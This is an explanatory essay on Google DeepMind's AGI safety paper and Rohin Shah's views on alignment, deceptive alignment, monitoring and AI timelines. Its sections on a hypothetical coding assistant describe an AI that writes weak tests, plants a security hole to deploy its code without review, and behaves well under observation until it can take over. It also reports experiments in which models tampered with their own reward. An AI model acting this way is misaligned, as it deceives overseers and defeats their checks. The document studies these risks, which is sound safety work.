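Gemini 3 Pro reached none of the critical levels. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that analyses company documents, reports that the newer model, like Gemini 3 Pro, reached the alert threshold for cyber but not the critical level. These findings do not cover later models such as 3.6 Flash, which existed by July 2026. The April 2026 framework also introduced tracked capability levels, which mark significant risks below the critical levels.

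### Training a model to want the right thing

To train an AI system well, developers need to tell its good behaviour from its bad. Shah and colleagues reason that overseers could rule out misalignment if they knew everything the system knew when it produced an output, and always judged the output correctly. Amplified oversight tries to approximate this for one output at a time. For example, an AI system might draft a contract of several thousand pages, too long for a lawyer to check every draft in full. A second system looks for flaws and points to a few lines. The lawyer decides whether those lines defeat the client's purpose, and the developers reward or penalise the first system accordingly. The team's mixed results with debate give reason to doubt that judges will always decide correctly.

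Even correct verdicts do not cover unfamiliar situations, so robust training uses a wider range of situations. Developers search for inputs that make the system fail, or pick cases it is uncertain about, then have overseers judge its behaviour there and train it on their verdicts. They repeat this as new failures appear, including after release. It is hard to know when to stop, because nobody can yet show that training has covered enough of the situations a system will meet. If a model turns out to be misaligned anyway, a second line of defence is meant to limit the harm it can do.

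Shah also described to 80,000 Hours a method for cases in which overseers would miss the problem. A coding system might write tests that are too easy and then write poor code that passes them. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success, also rewards the earlier step for the final result, so the system learns to write weak tests. Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, or MONA, trains each step only on an overseer's opinion of how useful that step will be, so the system gets no reward for weak tests when the code later passes them. The drawback is that the overseer also fails to reward brilliant steps they do not understand. If people had graded each move of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, in this way, it could not have learned the moves that surprised them.

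### How a coding assistant could become deceptive

Shah and colleagues trace misalignment to two sources, which they illustrate with an AI system that writes code. Human programmers review its pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program, and the system earns a reward for each one that goes into use. The developers want good code but reward any code that reviewers accept, so the system learns to write mediocre tests that its code passes easily and to take shortcuts when reviewers are unlikely to notice. This is specification gaming, in which a system exploits a flaw in what its designers asked for.

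In goal misgeneralization, a system carries an unintended goal from training into new situations. During training, a system that wants to write good code and one that wants its pull requests accepted may earn similar rewards, so the training data do not determine which goal it learns. The difference appears when developers trust the system enough to give it more permissions and less supervision. A system with the second goal can then submit a change containing a security hole and later use it to deploy its code without review.

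The two sources are harder to separate in the example than in the definitions, because the unwanted goal is exactly what the developers rewarded. Misgeneralization explains why the system keeps pursuing that goal over a longer period and in circumstances its training never covered.

The authors most fear deceptive alignment, in which a system knows that its long-term goal is unwanted and deliberately disempowers people to achieve it. A system that can plan might work out that its overseers would correct it if they knew its goal, which would give it a reason to behave well under observation and wait. In the authors' account, deceptive alignment requires three factors. They consider planning ability very likely to emerge, and specification gaming is already common. They rate the third, goal misgeneralization that produces harmful long-term goals, from "very unlikely to plausible". Because all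 three are necessary, deceptive alignment can be no more likely than this third factor. When they wrote, researchers had seen systems learn wrong goals, but not long-term ones.

Google tests for the abilities such a system would need. Gemini 3 Pro passed 3 of 11 tests of situational awareness, the ability to work out and use facts about its own circumstances, and 1 of 4 tests of stealth. Outside evaluators found that the model had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google DeepMind thought severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at situational awareness or stealth. That argument will stop holding as models improve, and Shah and colleagues had warned that arguments of this kind might soon no longer apply.

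In the Gemini 3 report, a model reached a critical capability level if it had enough stealth and situational awareness that Google could not rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google DeepMind's 2026 framework uses almost the same words for a tracked level, a weaker label that does not require a safety case. However, the tracked level comes with regular risk assessments, while the earlier level was exploratory and had no explicit criteria for accepting the risk.

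### Does training teach ambition?

Shah told 80,000 Hours that catastrophic misalignment is plausible enough to justify spending his career on it, but that he has seen no convincing argument that it would happen by default. He accepts that developers could easily accidentally teach AI to deceive. But he expects reinforcement learning to use tasks lasting a week or perhaps a month, not a year. A system trained on such tasks should learn to cheat for a high score by the end of the task, but taking over the world would require a much longer-term goal. He said that short-term deception might grow into long-term ambition and that no argument rules this out, but he would not predict it.

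Shah and colleagues cite an experiment by Denison and colleagues that fits this prediction. The researchers trained AI systems in settings that let them cheat in small ways, such as telling users what they wanted to hear. Occasionally the systems then tampered with their own code to change their reward. This was more serious cheating, but they were still seeking reward rather than pursuing a long-term goal.

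Shah discounts most of the evidence from current models, whether alarming or reassuring. Examples of scheming often look to him like role-play of an incompetent science-fiction villain, or like a model defending a value that people might endorse. Good behaviour does not reassure him much, because he became worried that people may be unable to follow the reasoning of superhuman systems, and that problem has hardly arisen yet. His position is consistent, but few observations could change his mind. One that he named is catching a system planting a security hole that it meant to use to steal its own weights.

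## Where Shah, the paper and outside readers disagree on timing and planning

Most early readers of the 2025 paper picked out its date for AGI. Jack Clark (2025), who works at Anthropic, remarked in his newsletter *Import AI 407* that Google DeepMind, usually understated, was now giving short timelines. Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025) placed the paper within a wider split between the Trump administration and many industry leaders, who wanted to beat China to AGI, and many of the scientists doing the work, who feared releasing it before anyone could control it. The headline of Nolan's Fortune article, *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030* (2025), presented a possibility as a prediction, although the article itself kept the word "plausibly".

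Zvi Mowshowitz gave the most detailed response in *On Google's Safety Plan*. He praised Google for publishing a plan at all and strongly agreed that powerful AI might arrive by 2030. He objected to how much the plan leaves until later, and to approximate continuity, the assumption that justifies the delay. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, told Nolan that the effort was admirable but that much more was needed, because people are far closer to building superhuman AI than to understanding how to control it.

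### A decade away, or plausible by 2030

Shah expects a longer wait than the paper's date of 2030 suggests. In December 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that AI barely on par with human AI researchers was "like a decade maybe" away. This is compatible with the paper, which describes a possibility, while Shah was giving a central guess. If AI has an even chance of reaching a milestone within ten years, and the chance is the same in each year it has not yet done so, it has a 29% chance of reaching it within five. Shah gave no such distribution, and a guess tightly concentrated around 2035 would make 2030 less likely, but he would have to be very confident in that guess for 2030 to be implausible.

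The milestones also differ, which widens the gap. Shah's is AI that barely matches existing practitioners in one field, AI research, a much lower bar than Exceptional AGI. Someone who expects the first in 2035 would normally expect the second later, unless AI research were one of the few things an Exceptional AGI did badly.

Google DeepMind's founders expect AGI sooner than Shah does. Nolan reported that Shane Legg's median for AGI had long been 2028, and that Demis Hassabis, the chief executive, had said in March 2025 that it was five to ten years off. The Free Press Journal reported that by October 2026 Hassabis expected it within two to three years.

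Shah's own guess has hardly changed. Many people shortened their timelines around January 2025 because of OpenAI's o1 and o3, reasoning models that learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. The use of reinforcement learning did not surprise Shah, who had thought since at least 2019 that powerful AI would need it. He would have been surprised if the skills learned this way had generalised as widely as instruction-following, which models learn on some tasks and apply to nearly all, but they generalised only a little. He said that if he had been tracking his forecast closely, he would probably have moved it slightly later.

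Newer evidence gives him some support. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared four measures of progress. Three sped up when reasoning models arrived, and all three lean heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and so supply rewards automatically. Progress did not speed up on the fourth, WeirdML V2, which allows a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Companies have not concentrated on training for those conditions. However, only about a year of the WeirdML data predates reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a change.

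The weak point in Shah's argument is that skills don't need to carry over from one task to another if companies can train each one directly. He acknowledged that models had become much better at working autonomously partly because companies started training them for it. AI research is the skill an AI company has most reason to train next. It may also be one of the hardest to train, because it can take months to find out whether a research idea was good. A decade makes more sense if that delay is hard to overcome.

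Some critics reject the forecast altogether. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of cognitive science, has written that AI based on language models cannot match human intelligence in every domain, particularly in common sense and in learning from few examples. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told TechCrunch that AGI is too loosely defined to be "rigorously evaluated scientifically", as Nolan reports. A Google spokesperson replied that the paper's protections suit more than one definition. That is a good defence of the protections, since a company can monitor a system whatever anyone calls it, but the forecast still lacks an agreed test. Shah's milestone is easier to check, since a company will know whether it still needs its human researchers.

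### A better tool or a new researcher

Shah also thinks that people expect an intelligence explosion too soon because they confuse better tools with new researchers. He starts from a theory of economic growth that he associates with a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer. In this theory, more people have more ideas, and anyone can copy an idea once it exists. For most of history, the resulting technology supported still more people, so growth sped up. From roughly the nineteenth century, people used the gains to live better rather than to have more children. Growth then settled at about 3% a year, as better tools and more researchers made up for ideas becoming harder to find.

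AI that can do research, rather than merely help human researchers, would restore the older pattern, because a company could turn its gains into more researchers by running more copies. Shah's test case is the "superhuman coder", a system that can implement any experiment far faster than a person. Many forecasters expect an explosion soon after one exists, but he told 80,000 Hours that it would be more like the microscope. It would have ideas about code, but he thinks coding is less than half of AI research. He cites chip design as a precedent. Engineers presumably once drew circuits by hand, and software now does most of that work. He guesses that this made each engineer about ten times as productive over two decades, yet chips kept improving at the same rate.

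Simple arithmetic supports Shah. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the researcher works only twice as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. That limit disappears only when AI takes over the other half too. Shah admits there will be no sharp line between partial and full automation.

The evidence from 2026 is close to that limit. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, judged that AI had made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to accelerate progress greatly. In November METR, which measures how long AI can work by itself, published a higher estimate for Anthropic. According to Globaia, METR concluded that the company's rate of progress had about doubled, and warned that the public has to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal. A doubling might be the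 most that a very good tool can achieve, in which case the rate should level off. It might instead be the start of an explosion in which AI begins to supply the ideas, and the rate should then keep rising as the models improve.

Even then, Shah expects the change to take years, not months. He imagines that the first automated researcher would be less clever than a human one and would make up for it by reasoning at enormous length and exploring dead ends that a person would avoid. It might cost more than the person it replaced. Costs would then fall, and progress would accelerate once AI became cheaper than human researchers. He sees a decent chance that the explosion would last five to ten years, depending on when one starts counting.

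Shah and colleagues prepare for faster progress than Shah himself predicts, partly as a precaution. They cite a forecast by Tom Davidson of three years between AI that can do 20% of human mental work and AI that can do nearly all of it. Shah's point about cost is also less reassuring if companies are racing. A company that cannot hire enough good researchers may be willing to pay more than a human salary for artificial ones, especially if its rivals are doing the same.

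### How straight is the line?

Shah would rather measure an explosion than argue about when a tool becomes a researcher. He worked with Ho and colleagues on a way to do this, in a study that Google DeepMind paid for. The difficulty is that benchmarks wear out. An early model scores zero on a hard test and a recent one gets nearly everything right on an easy test, so no single test can compare them. The researchers get round this with their common scale for models and benchmarks, which rests on one equation:

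score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α controls how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

A computer then searches for the values that best reproduce 1,324 known scores. These cover only about a fifth of the possible pairings of models and benchmarks, but two models that were never run on the same benchmark can be linked through other models that share benchmarks with each of them. Because only the difference between C and D affects the score, the researchers fix the scale by giving a benchmark called WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the equation then predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%.

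The calculation uses no release dates, but when the researchers plotted the best models against time, they found a roughly straight line rising by 0.55 units a year, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Shah agreed with his interviewer that this suggests AI is still a tool. He expects an explosion to bend the line upwards.

A straight line on this scale can still mean very fast change. Ho and colleagues related capability to the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. In their fit, a year's gain of 0.55 units multiplies the time horizon by e^(3.69 × 0.55), or 7.6, so it doubles about every four months. If the line continues to October 2028, the best AI will handle tasks that take a person 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. They call this forecast naive, but it fits poorly with Shah's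 decade, because an AI that could complete a four-month project would be doing much of what a researcher does, unless benchmarks leave out the hardest parts of research.

They may well do so. The benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and few of them resemble real work. The method also reduces each model to one number, although Claude models, for instance, did better than predicted on a coding test and worse on one that uses images. The weighting is somewhat arbitrary, because splitting one benchmark into two would double its influence. Shah accepts these criticisms. He also thinks companies train towards the tests, but that this makes little difference to the overall shape as long as the practice doesn't get steadily worse.

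However, the line is less straight than he suggested. The study found a speed-up around April 2024 that fell just short of the doubling it required to count as an acceleration. Epoch AI now publishes a rescaled version of the measure, and its data on models up to August 2026 make the change clearer. Between September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, and June 2026, the best score rose from 137 to 162. That is 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that do not reason at length.

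For its April 2026 report, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and checked how well each predicted the next six months. Across the three measures that had sped up, two straight lines, one for each kind of model, described the data best. Several upward-bending curves also did well on individual measures, so the growth rate remains uncertain.

Progress has been roughly linear since late 2024, but faster than before. This is a problem for Shah's test, because the acceleration came with new training methods and heavier use of computing power, and can be explained without AI doing the research. A second acceleration could have an equally ordinary cause. The test may also be too slow. In simulations with moderate noise, Ho and colleagues needed two to three months to detect a doubling in the rate of progress. That is soon enough if an intelligence explosion takes years, as Shah expects,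 but not if it takes months.

### Smooth progress and sudden danger

Shah also relies on continuity when planning safety tests. He told 80,000 Hours that developers should not have to test for dangerous capabilities just before every release, because tight launch schedules encourage quick tests. He argues that an earlier test result is good enough if that model was recent and safely below the danger level, and the next one cannot be far ahead of it. Mowshowitz calls the continuity assumption "scary as all hell". He writes that GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 already looked like jumps to outsiders, and he expects bigger jumps once AI speeds up its own development.

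His better argument is that danger can arrive suddenly even if ability grows smoothly. Suppose an attack has 20 steps and fails if any step fails. An AI that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete the attack about 1% of the time. That rises to 12% at 90% per step, 36% at 95% and 82% at 99%. Testers who recorded only completed attacks would see almost no successes before the rate rose sharply, but they would see the rise coming if they measured each step.

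Shah and colleagues consider threshold effects the most compelling argument against their view that AI capabilities won't jump suddenly. They worry, for example, that some level of coherent reasoning might unlock many abilities at once. They answer that other technologies also have thresholds, yet sudden progress is rare. That answer is reasonable for overall capability but less reassuring about severe harm, which they expect to depend on carrying out complex plans reliably.

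A model's behaviour may be harder to predict than its ability. Shah said that a model's inclination to do harm could change a great deal from one version to the next, because small changes in the later stages of training can have large effects. He does want tests before release when the argument for a model's safety depends on its good behaviour. Here he partly agrees with Mowshowitz, who also objects to assuming that smooth gains in ability bring smooth changes in behaviour.

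Mowshowitz accepts that Google should plan mainly for gradual progress. He also wants a rougher plan for a sudden jump that settles in advance who must raise the alarm, when, and what happens next, because the pressure to keep quiet would be great. This seems a modest request, since an emergency procedure takes much less work than protections against every imaginable system, and Google could revise it as often as it liked.

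### Leaving superintelligence for later

The paper divides risks into those that need work now and those that can wait for better evidence. Shah and colleagues put superintelligence, meaning intelligence far beyond any human's, in the second group because it would probably have abilities that nobody has yet thought of. They also defer goal drift, in which a system that keeps learning while people use it might revise its basic concepts, and its goals could change with them, undoing its safety training. The paper does address goal misgeneralization, which can happen without such learning when a system meets a situation that its training did not cover.

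The paper described goal drift as some way off because AI was poor at learning new skills while in use. It cited ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI, as a test of this ability. According to the paper, models at the time could do only limited step-by-step reasoning internally, a tradeoff that made them efficient to train. Mowshowitz suspected that this view of goal drift was already wrong.

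Newer evidence supports them. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI improves with experience. The first results suggested that it struggles to. But one game is weak grounds for deferring work on a risk, and companies have strong commercial reasons to fix this weakness. Deferral is sensible only if someone keeps checking, as the paper recommends.

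Shah defends a limited planning horizon on principle. He told 80,000 Hours that he usually looks between three months and five years ahead, and that it would be "sheer hubris" to think anyone had found every problem superintelligence might raise. He gave an example of a problem he sees no need to solve today, from anthropics, the study of how to reason from the fact of one's own existence. The right conclusion in some anthropic puzzles depends on who is reasoning, so a perfectly aligned AI could correctly reach a different answer from a human's. People would then have to decide whether to let it answer for them.

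Current models do their hardest reasoning in text that people can read, and Shah guesses that monitoring this text will remain useful for four or five years, which is long enough for many generations of models. His team is already thinking about what to do afterwards. If it found itself unprepared for the next stage, he said, the options would include slowing down, pausing, or going to governments. The company's leaders would decide whether to slow down or pause, and his team could only advise them.

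However, waiting for evidence does not help with failures that allow no second try. The paper gives the example of the Manhattan Project, when scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and had to rule it out by theory because they could not learn from a failed test. Shah accepts that AI will similarly go, at some point, from being unable to take over to being able to, and that safety methods that worked before must still work afterwards. A system able to identify that point could behave perfectly until it got there. Shah replies that researchers can study many of the underlying problems, such as how to oversee a system more capable than its overseers, while the systems are still weak. That should improve the methods, but good behaviour from a weak system cannot show whether the system is waiting until it can take over.

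The paper's longer-term plan is bootstrapping, in which each generation of aligned AI helps to align the next. Shah and colleagues point out that this works only if training produces an aligned system. Monitoring and access controls might stop a misaligned system from causing a disaster, but they would not make it do honest research, and people might be unable to tell that the research was dishonest. Mowshowitz recalls that his part of the field once regarded alignment research as the last job to give an AI, because it requires such trustworthy and capable systems. He does not think the job has become easier, and he accepts giving it to AI only because there seem to be no practical alternatives left.

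Bootstrapping also requires companies to give safety research enough computing power, and outsiders cannot easily verify that they do. Globaia reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusions.

Mowshowitz suggests an experiment that could narrow part of the disagreement now. People who cannot program would judge code written by AI, with only AI to help them. They would play the role that weak models had in the team's early debate experiments. If they regularly approved bad code, there would be little reason to expect experts to oversee superhuman systems. If they judged the code well, that would be weaker evidence that such oversight works, because an AI too weak to take over has less to gain by deceiving its judges.
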